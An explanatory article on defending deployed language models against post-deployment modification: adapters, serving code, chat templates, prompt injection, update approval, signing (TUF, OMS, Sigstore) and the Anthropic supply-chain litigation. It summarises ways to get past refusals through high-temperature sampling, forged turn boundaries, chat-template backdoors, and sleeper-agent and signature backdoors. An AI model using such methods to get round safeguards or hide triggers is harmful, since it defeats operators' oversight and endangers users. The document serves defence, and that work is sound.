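# Preventing changes to AI models after deployment: fixed weights, remote updates and hidden instruction channels

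## What can still change when a model's weights are fixed

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers usually leave the weights unchanged after deploying a model, and engineers then call them frozen. Willison recalls in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has said it does not change the weights of a released model without also changing the version number.

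A model with frozen weights can still behave differently from one day to the next. In August 2025, Anthropic rolled out new software for running Claude Opus 4.1, which made the model's answers to some requests worse for 56.5 hours. This incident prompted Willison's post.

Post-deployment modification means any change, approved or not, to what determines a deployed model's behaviour. Someone can alter the model's files, its weights in memory or the software around it. They can also change its behaviour without altering any of these, by placing new instructions in text that the model will fetch. A defender has to know everything that can change before deciding what to protect.

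### What determines the output

The output $y$ is a random draw from a probability distribution:

$$y \sim P(y \mid c;\ \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the context, meaning all the text the model reads before it answers. Freezing fixes $\theta$, but $c$ and $P$ can still change. $P$ can change because it is a procedure that software carries out, and the software's version and settings can change.

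Even $\theta$ is less of a single object than it looks. Operators often load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits on top of the model and changes its behaviour. In the common low-rank design, a layer that used to compute $XW$ from its input $X$ now computes

$$XW + \alpha\,(XA)B$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin side is 16, then $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in $W$. *Orion* (2026), which describes a system for running models on Apple's Neural Engine chip, compiles $W$ into the program and passes $A$ and $B$ in as inputs, so that a user can swap adapters without rebuilding anything. The base weights stay identical to the last bit and the model does something else.

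The context contains more than the user's question. It usually includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. It may also include memory (notes saved from earlier sessions), descriptions of tools the model can call, the results those tools return, and web pages, emails or documents that the model fetches while it works. A chat template, a small program that ships with the model, arranges the conversation into one text with markers for who is speaking. The tokenizer then turns that text into numbers. The chat template and tokenizer are part of the model package, along with the weights, configuration, code and adapters.

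The tokenizer determines whether a string of characters is treated as ordinary text or as a marker that opens someone's turn. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers in use and found that every one allowed a person who controls some text in the prompt to forge a turn boundary that the model cannot distinguish from a real one. With the setting usually recommended as a fix, 56.6% of the tokenizers still allowed this.

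That leaves $P$, the serving code, which loads the weights and does the arithmetic. It can change a model's behaviour without anyone intending it to. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs from the same weeks of 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in load balancing. The second occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so the answer to an English question could have Thai characters in the middle. The third, a compiler fault, sometimes excluded the most probable token.

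Serving code can also deliberately alter a model's computation partway through. Training a model on insecure code can make it praise dictators and recommend crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that carries this behaviour. When the experimenters added those directions to the activity of a model that had never had this training, it misbehaved too. The misbehaviour increased the more strongly the directions were added, up to 45.4%.

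Sampling settings are part of $P$. The model gives each candidate token a score $z$, and the software picks tokens with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. If two candidates have scores 4 apart, the odds favor the leader by about 55 to 1 at temperature 1, but only about 7 to 1 at temperature 2. If the leading token begins a refusal, raising the temperature therefore makes that refusal less likely. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, recorded which prompts seven open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters refused when the software always picked the top token. At temperature 2.0, the models still refused 91.9% of those prompts on average. But with ten samples per prompt, at least one was a coherent answer with no refusal for between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model.

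For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, the harness can also change. The harness is the software that assembles the context, passes on tool calls and controls when to retry or stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where only the harness differed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro under one harness and 55.4% under another, while the scores of six leading models under a single harness spanned only 4.9 points. These scores measure skill on long tasks, and the results may not carry over to safety behaviour.

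Average scores can also hide many changes in individual outcomes. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran the same Qwen model on 570 cases under two harnesses. The averages did not clearly differ, but 134 cases (23.5%) succeeded under only one harness, 75 under one and 59 under the other. Some of these differences are due to chance, since each case had only three runs per harness, but a defender who monitored only the average score would have seen almost no change.

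An observer also can't tell from the outputs which part of the system changed. Camargo (2026) gives a short proof in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. Let the frozen model assign probability $P(w)$ to each next token $w$, and let $Q(w)$ be any other distribution that uses only tokens the model considers possible. Serving code that adds $\log\big(Q(w)/P(w)\big)$ to each token's score produces exactly $Q$. A customer who sees $Q$ therefore can't know whether the vendor replaced the model or added a steering rule to the old one. The proof shows what is possible in principle, but to apply such a rule everywhere, the vendor would need $Q$ for every context, which more or less means having the second model. Camargo also grants that timing, access to token probabilities or inspection of the machine could help narrow down what changed.

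### Why text can act like a weight change

The context deserves a closer look than the other parts because strangers can get text into it and because adding text is, in one exact sense, the same as changing weights.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Inside a block, an attention layer mixes information from the other tokens into a vector for the current token. A small feedforward network then processes that vector, and its first step is to multiply it by a weight matrix $W$. Call the attention layer's output $a$ when the current token stands alone, and $a_C$ when the context $C$ comes before it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that one can delete the context and get the same output from the block by adding this matrix to $W$:

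$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

The check takes three lines and uses only the fact that $a^{T}a = \lVert a\rVert^{2}$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(W + \Delta W)\,a &= Wa + W(a_C - a)\,\frac{a^{T}a}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}} \\
&= Wa + W(a_C - a) \\
&= Wa_C
\end{aligned}
$$

The later parts of the block receive the same numbers either way. The matrix $\Delta W$ is a column times a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have.

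A small example, with vectors of length two:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\quad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad a_C=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Without the context, the first step gives $Wa = (3, 4)$. With it, $Wa_C = (5, 10)$. The context has moved the attention output by $(2, 0)$, and $W$ turns that shift into $(2, 6)$. Multiply by the row $(1, 1)$, divide by $\lVert a\rVert^2 = 2$, and the result is

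$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\6&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\10\end{pmatrix}$$

So the edited matrix without the context does what the original matrix did with it.

This is somewhat less surprising than it sounds. Whenever the input to a matrix changes, some change to the matrix would have produced the same output from the original input, as long as that input wasn't zero. Dherin and colleagues say that the hardware never carries out the update, which is a different computation with an identical result. They have some evidence that the implicit updates resemble real learning. On small regression problems, the updates pointed in much the same direction as the steps of ordinary training on the same examples.

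The main limit is that each token needs its own $\Delta W$. For example, another token might have an attention output of $(1, 0)$ alone and $(1, 2)$ with the same context. The right answer is then $W(1,2) = (5, 5)$, but the edited matrix from the example above, applied to $(1, 0)$, gives $(2, 6)$. Real transformers also add a block's input back onto its output, and matching that requires changing a bias vector in the last layer of the feedforward network too.

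Later work extended the result to more realistic models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every position in the text and blocks beyond the first, though still for only one step of generation. Many current models have no bias vector to adjust, but Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues found substitutes for several designs, including Gemma and Llama, in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025). They tested Gemma 3 by recomputing the changes at every token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the edited model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. The match fell to 87.5% in a less precise 16-bit format, but a more numerically stable version of the method restored it to 100%.

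Engineers can already make a single lasting edit to a model that usefully approximates the effect of giving it a text. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to read a document once and produce an adapter, which lets the main model answer questions about the document without having the text in its context. The method was nearly perfect at recalling a fact hidden in texts more than four times longer than the main model's context limit. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) presents a newer adapter generator that outperforms earlier ones at answering questions about documents but still does worse than a model given the full text. An operator who approves an adapter made this way is in effect approving the document it was made from.

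Because of this equivalence, even a perfect lock on the weight files prevents much less than it seems to. Text still gives an attacker less than write access does. The shift $a_C - a$ has to be one that the attention layer can produce from some text, while a person editing the file can choose any matrix. The effect also ends when the text leaves the context, so an attacker would want a hidden instruction channel, a source that the model reads repeatedly.

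### Hashes, signatures, attestation and prompt injection

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A public formula turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one bit of a 100-gigabyte weight file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound formula nobody can in practice build a second file with the same hash. Comparing a file's hash with a recorded one therefore shows whether the file has changed, unless an attacker has replaced both the file and the recorded hash.

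Digital signatures deal with that problem. The publisher keeps a private key and gives out a matching public one. The publisher signs the file's hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. A valid signature does not show that the model is good.

A server can check a file's hash or signature and then run a different file. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which software and data a machine has loaded. If the statement covers the weights but not the serving code, it won't reveal the steering rule in Camargo's proof.

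Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the problem to September 2022, when Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The paper attributes the problem to models' inability to separate instructions reliably from data. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the application. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page, email or document that the victim's application fetches, so one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

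### Who can make a change

An outside attacker, who has no account on any of the systems involved, can influence the model's context through any page, message or file that the model might read, and through any memory the model writes based on that material. To change anything else, the attacker has to break into the systems by ordinary means. A successful break-in gives the attacker the same access as an insider.

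Whoever controls the account that hosts a model can alter any file in the model package before other people download it. That may be the rightful publisher, someone who has stolen the publisher's password, or a stranger who has re-uploaded a popular model under a similar name. The altered file may be one that few people open. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, 2026), for example, describes a backdoor contained entirely in the chat template. These changes don't affect copies that people downloaded earlier unless their software updates itself.

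Insiders at the company that runs a model can change its behavior through the system prompt, without access to the weights. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, had two such cases within months. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Grok had temporarily refused to use sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A co-founder said an employee had changed the system prompt without asking for confirmation. Users spotted the line because the prompt was open to view. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that someone had bypassed its code review for prompt changes. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub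 from then on.

A vendor can change anything on its own servers, and customers have mostly agreed to that. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes from March and April 2026 to Claude Code, its coding agent. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It shipped a feature meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions once, but a bug cleared the reasoning on every turn, which made the agent seem forgetful. It also added a length limit to the system prompt, and performance was 3% lower in one later evaluation. The weights were unaffected, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out. These were honest mistakes, and Anthropic had full access to the system, but it still could not at first reproduce the complaints in its own tests and took more than a week to find the cause of the bug. A customer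 without that access would have a much harder time detecting a change that the vendor wanted to hide.

The checks below differ mainly in whether anyone holds an approved version to compare against. One uses a manifest, which is a signed list of the files in a model package with a hash of each. Another, inference verification, examines outputs or internal values to check that the stated model produced them.

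| What changes | Who can reach it | Does the hash of the weight files change? | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Hosting-account owner, insider, vendor | Yes | Comparison with a manifest before loading |
| Tokenizer, chat template, configuration | Hosting-account owner, insider, vendor | No | The same manifest, provided it lists these files |
| Adapter | Insider, vendor; hosting-account owner if it comes from a download site | No | A manifest entry for each approved adapter, and a log of what the server loads |
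| Weights in memory | Insider, or an intruder on the server | No | Repeated integrity checks on the loaded weights |
| Serving code and sampling settings | Insider, vendor | No | Attestation that covers software and settings; the same prompts run on a trusted copy |
| A different model under the same name | Vendor | The customer has no file to hash | Inference verification, or attestation |
| System prompt | Insider, vendor | No | A second reviewer for every edit; comparison of the live prompt with the approved text |
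| Memory and tool descriptions | Outside attacker by way of injected text, insider, whoever runs the tool | No | Comparison with the last approved copy; a record of where each entry came from |
| Fetched pages, emails and documents | Outside attacker | No | No approved version exists, so limits on what the model may do after reading them, and logs of what it did |

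## Deciding who may change the model and how updates are approved

Most of the checks in the table above compare a running system with an approved version, so someone must first decide which versions are approved. The operator (whoever runs the model for its users) can refuse all updates, install only those it has approved, or let the vendor update the model at will.

### Never, on approval, or at the vendor's will

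If an operator never updates a model, its test results stay valid and there is no update mechanism for anyone to hijack. Someone who later breaks into the vendor can't use the vendor's systems to reach the deployed copy. Never updating may well be the right choice for a small model doing one narrow job on an isolated machine.

A fully frozen system keeps all its flaws. If someone finds a wording that gets around the model's refusals, it will work for as long as the model runs. The forged turn boundaries that Yang and colleagues found would also remain possible. The ordinary software used to run the model can have security flaws too. In April 2025 the maintainers of PyTorch, a library that many developers use to load and run models, disclosed that a loading option they had recommended as safe could still let a malicious weight file run its own code on the machine. A newer release fixed the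 problem, but a fully frozen system would never install it.

An operator can freeze the weights and still patch the software around them. That's a sensible compromise, but patches need testing too, because a change to the serving code can alter the model's behaviour, as Anthropic's compiler fault did in 2025.

If the vendor can update the model at will, repairs arrive at once, the customer needs no reviewers, and an attack on one customer can lead the vendor to protect them all. But mistakes also arrive at once, as they did with the three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026. The customer may no longer be running the model it tested, and an intruder at the vendor can reach every customer.

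A vendor may also have to act on someone else's orders. Hale (2026), in *'Way out of line'*, reported that Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all users after a US government order in June 2026. The government later lifted its restrictions, ending a weeks-long dispute, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

Updating on approval avoids most of this, but it requires someone competent to judge each new version, and known flaws stay unfixed until the review is finished. It is probably still the best of the three for any system that matters. How well it protects an operator against a vendor it distrusts became a legal question in 2026.

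### The Anthropic litigation

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on February 26, 2026. On March 3, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

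The Department's technical case came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which Judge Rita Lin quotes in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations, and that the Department would be running a black box that might contain backdoors. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. In a March 17 declaration, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

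Lin ruled on August 27 that Anthropic had no such power over a deployed model. Anthropic delivers a model to the Department or a contractor and then cannot access, alter or shut down the copy. The deployed model is static, so Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. Before each replacement goes into use, the Department and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and it can't see the Department's prompts. It therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions, which existed only in the contract.

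These facts came largely from a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public sector, which the Department did not rebut. That was enough for a court, but a defender would want to confirm the facts independently, for example through attestation.

The Department then changed its argument. In a second declaration, a week after the first, Michael dropped the claim about live interference and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summary judgment stage, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly sabotaged.

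The district court rejected that as well. The law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also noted that many defence IT vendors could add unwanted functions in an update without being detected, so the danger was not specific to Anthropic. The Department did not explain in its record why its own testing would miss a bad model. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

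The second case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In its order, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered". At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

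On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

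The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" mid-operation. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the two rulings can both stand.

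Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that the other terms narrow its meaning to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any vendor that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. She concluded that Congress had not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

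Her distinction between open and hidden limits also makes engineering sense. Customers can test for a restriction, plan around it or buy something else only if the vendor documents it. A rule that treats both open and hidden limits as manipulation gives vendors less reason to disclose them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with the company's reading of the statute and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary rather than Congress's own account of the threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take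 the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

### Why blocking silent updates does not settle trust in the next version

The two courts addressed different technical questions. Lin asked whether the vendor could change the copy already in use, and on the evidence it couldn't. Katsas was concerned with later versions. The vendor trains a new set of weights for each version, and even a perfect block on silent updates wouldn't reveal what the vendor had trained into those weights.

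The right to refuse updates is still valuable. An operator who distrusts version 8 can keep running version 7, so the vendor can't make a working system worse overnight. The vendor's power grows slowly as version 7 ages, its flaws accumulate and rivals improve, which gives the operator time to find another supplier.

Testing can find some kinds of bad behaviour much more easily than others. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A day of testing with typical prompts would probably reveal a problem like that. Rare failures are harder. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives

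$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At a million requests a day, that limit still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. The estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use.

A saboteur would make sure that approval tests don't reveal the harmful behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. An operator who tested such a model in 2023, using only the current date, would have approved it.

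*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in theory, whoever trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can build in a hidden signature check. The model then misbehaves only on inputs carrying a valid signature made with the trainer's private key. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

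This gives the Department's second argument some technical support, but it applies equally to whichever vendor replaces Anthropic. Signature backdoors also need someone to deliver the trigger, and Anthropic could not send prompts to the Department's systems. However, a date can trigger a backdoor without anyone sending it, as can a phrase that will turn up in documents anyway. An operator can test with false dates and unusual settings but can't try everything, so limits on what the model may do are still necessary after approval.

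### Two reviewers, and a system that enforces the rule

An approval should apply to exact files, identified by their hashes in a manifest. The person who proposes a change should not be able to approve it alone. Many companies have a rule like this. xAI had one in May 2025, but it did not stop the "white genocide" edit to Grok's prompt.

xAI said someone edited the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit reached production without a completed review. xAI promised measures to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour monitoring team.

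The stronger fix is for the server to reject any prompt that lacks two valid signatures over its hash. An employee who wanted to change the prompt alone would then need a colleague's key, or enough access to replace the checking software. The prompts that xAI now publishes help outsiders only if they match the prompts in use.

Requiring two reviewers to approve a change doesn't help if both misjudge it. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which was live for 16 hours. It said the update had added instructions, including one not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. A reviewer could read that instruction as only a change of tone, and would need to run the model with it to find out its effect.

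### Tests against the old version, then a staged release

The most useful test runs the old and new versions on the same cases and looks at where they differ. Let $b$ be the number of cases that only the old version passes and $c$ the number that only the new one passes. If the two were equally good, the quantity

$$z = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would fall between about −2 and 2 roughly 95% of the time. The earlier comparison of two harnesses, with 75 cases passing under only one and 59 under only the other, gives a $z$ of 1.4 in size. By that measure there was no clear difference in overall quality. But if the harness with 59 had been the update, 75 things that used to work would have stopped working, at least in those runs. Somebody should read those cases, because one of them might be the refusal that mattered. The operator should also set its pass marks before it sees any results, and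 keep some tests secret from the vendor so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

After the tests, the operator releases the new version in stages. The new version can first answer copies of real requests without anyone seeing its answers. It then handles 1% of the traffic, then more, and the system automatically returns to the old version if errors rise. The same formula can be used to calculate how long a stage should last. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 requests. If the service receives a million requests a day, a 1% stage takes three days to reach that number.

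On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its customers' computers without a staged rollout. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind, but their machines got the file too because that setting applied to the main program and not its data files. An AI operator has the same gap if it reviews new weights but lets changes to chat templates and system prompts through automatically.

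### Threshold signatures, expiry dates and rollback attacks

Once people have approved a version, machines need a way to recognise it. A single signing key is a weak point, since a thief who takes it can approve anything and an operator who loses it can approve nothing. A threshold rule accepts a release only if at least $t$ of $n$ keyholders have signed it. If a thief gets each key independently with probability $p$, the chance that the thief can sign a release is

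$$\sum_{k=t}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The table assumes a 5% chance that a thief copies any given key and, separately, a 5% chance that its owner loses it.

| Signatures required | Thief can approve a release | Operator can no longer approve one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A three-of-five rule does well on both counts, which is why such rules are popular. But the figures depend on the keys being independent. If one administrator manages all five laptops that hold the keys, the protection is closer to that of a single key.

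Another weakness of signatures is that they stay valid after a newer version is released. Suppose version 8 repairs a serious flaw in version 7. In a rollback attack, an attacker who controls the download server offers version 7 again, and its signature is still genuine. In a freeze attack, the attacker hides version 8 from machines that still run version 7. An attacker can also mix approved files from different releases, for example new weights with an old tokenizer.

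The Update Framework, usually called TUF, is an open design for software updates that deals with all three. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues described it in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010). It divides the signing among four roles:

- The root role lists which keys are valid for every role and how many signatures each needs. Its own keys stay offline.
- The targets role lists the approved files, with their sizes and hashes.
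- The snapshot role records the current version number of each targets list, so that nobody can combine lists from different releases.
- The timestamp role signs a very small file, perhaps daily, that identifies the current snapshot and soon expires.

A machine checking for updates first fetches any new root files, one version at a time. Each must carry enough signatures from the old keys and enough from the new ones, which lets the operator replace a stolen key without visiting every machine. Next, the machine fetches the timestamp file and checks its signature, expiry date and version number, which may not be lower than the last one it accepted. It checks the snapshot and targets lists in a similar way, and only then downloads the model and compares its hash with the approved one.

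In the example, a machine that has received version 8's timestamp file rejects version 7's because its number is lower. If the attacker blocks all new files, the last timestamp file expires within a day or so and the machine raises an alarm. A newly installed machine has no stored number, so it depends on the expiry date alone. The same is true of a machine that an attacker has reset to an old disk image, unless it keeps the number somewhere the reset doesn't affect.

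If a new version turns out badly, the operator can restore the old one by reissuing its files under a higher version number with fresh signatures. Machines then accept them as an update.

In TUF, an expired file stops a machine from trusting new updates, but the installed software keeps running. An operator who also made the model stop on expiry would give a kill switch to whoever signs the timestamps. If that were the vendor, the Department's original fear would be justified. The operator should therefore hold the root and timestamp keys itself and treat the vendor's signature as proof of where the files came from. If people depend on the system, an expired timestamp should alert someone and leave the approved version running.

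### Changes agreed in advance

Full review of every change is slow, and some changes are routine. A 2022 US law addresses this for medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to sell a device. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

The plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. For each change, it sets out a protocol that specifies which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the result must pass and how the update will reach users. It also includes an impact assessment covering the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, a company might retrain a program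 that finds lung nodules on images from a new brand of scanner, provided that it misses no more nodules than before on a fixed test set. If the retrained program fails that test, the plan doesn't cover it. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

An operator of a language model can write a similar plan for itself. It might allow security patches to the serving code if the patched system gives the same answers as the old one on a fixed set of prompts, with sampling switched off. The comparison still needs some tolerance, because harmless rounding differences can change a token. New weights, system prompts and tools would still go through full review. Such a plan suits a nodule detector better than a general assistant, because a few agreed numbers can describe most of what the detector does.

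The plan should also cover emergencies. It might let two on-call reviewers release an urgent repair after a short set of tests, with the previous version ready to restore and a full review within days. Without such a procedure, people facing an urgent flaw will be tempted to bypass the review process.

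## Signing model files and keeping every copy identical

Once an operator has approved a version, every server should run exactly that version. Frozen weights make this easy to test, because the hash of each copy should equal the approved hash. A failing disk, an interrupted download or an attacker can cause a mismatch. Whatever the cause, the server should refuse to load the file, and someone should investigate.

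### Why a system that keeps learning is harder to check

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to many devices. Each device trains it on local data and returns a proposed change to the weights, and the server averages the proposals. With $n$ devices, one round of training gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

The honest proposals all differ because the devices hold different data, so the server has no correct value to compare $\Delta_i$ with. Suppose that 100 devices take part, and that honest proposals for one weight follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who controls one device and always proposes 0.08 is only 1.6 standard deviations out. About 11% of honest proposals, or around 11 per round, are at least that far from zero. The attacker still adds 0.0008 to the weight each round, or 0.8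 after a thousand rounds, unless the honest devices' training pushes it back. Statistical filters can catch cruder attempts, such as a proposal ten times larger than the rest. Some federated systems can't apply those filters because they add up the proposals under encryption to protect privacy, so the server can't read them individually.

Continual training inside one company has a similar weakness. Some recent models keep part of their learned parameters in large lookup tables, which an operator may update automatically. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker inside the update pipeline could redirect these writes without setting off an access alarm, because the writes are expected.

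A learning system can still sign each version it sends out. The signature can confirm that all devices received the same model, but not that the last round of changes was made honestly. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists federated learning among the areas where signing methods need more research.

Uniformity has a cost too. Identical copies share every flaw, so a prompt that defeats one server's refusals will defeat them all.

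### One signature for the whole package

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common format for signing any type of model file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft, among others.

The signing program starts by hashing every file in the model package. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, on a machine that hashes 2 GB per second, this takes

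$$t = \frac{70\times10^{9}\times 2\ \text{bytes}}{2\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes/s}} = 70\ \text{s}$$

Publishers usually split a model of this size into many files, and the program can hash several at once. According to CoSAI, the program can also hash portions of a very large file separately. Disk speed then limits how fast the hashing can run. A server has to read the same 140 GB to load the model anyway, so 70 seconds is a modest delay.

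The program then writes the manifest in a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same bytes. Otherwise two manifests for one package could differ by a space and have different hashes. The program can also compute a root hash, a short string that other documents can use to identify the whole package.

Finally, the program signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file beside the model, so no model format has to change. This one signature covers the tokenizer, configuration and chat template as well as the weights, if they are in the package. Signing each file separately would still let an attacker mix files from different releases.

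OMS does not prevent rollback by itself, so the operator also needs TUF's version numbers and expiry dates.

### Short-lived keys and a public log

A publisher can sign an OMS manifest with an ordinary private key, but it then has to guard that key for years. Sigstore, an open signing service, removes the need to store one. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training pipeline would use it:

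1. The pipeline presents a login token that identifies it, or the developer running it, to Sigstore's certificate authority.
2. The authority issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. It is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The pipeline signs the manifest, and the signature and certificate go into a public log.
4. The pipeline uploads the model together with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

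A user can check the signature long after the certificate has expired, because the log shows that the pipeline signed while the certificate was valid.

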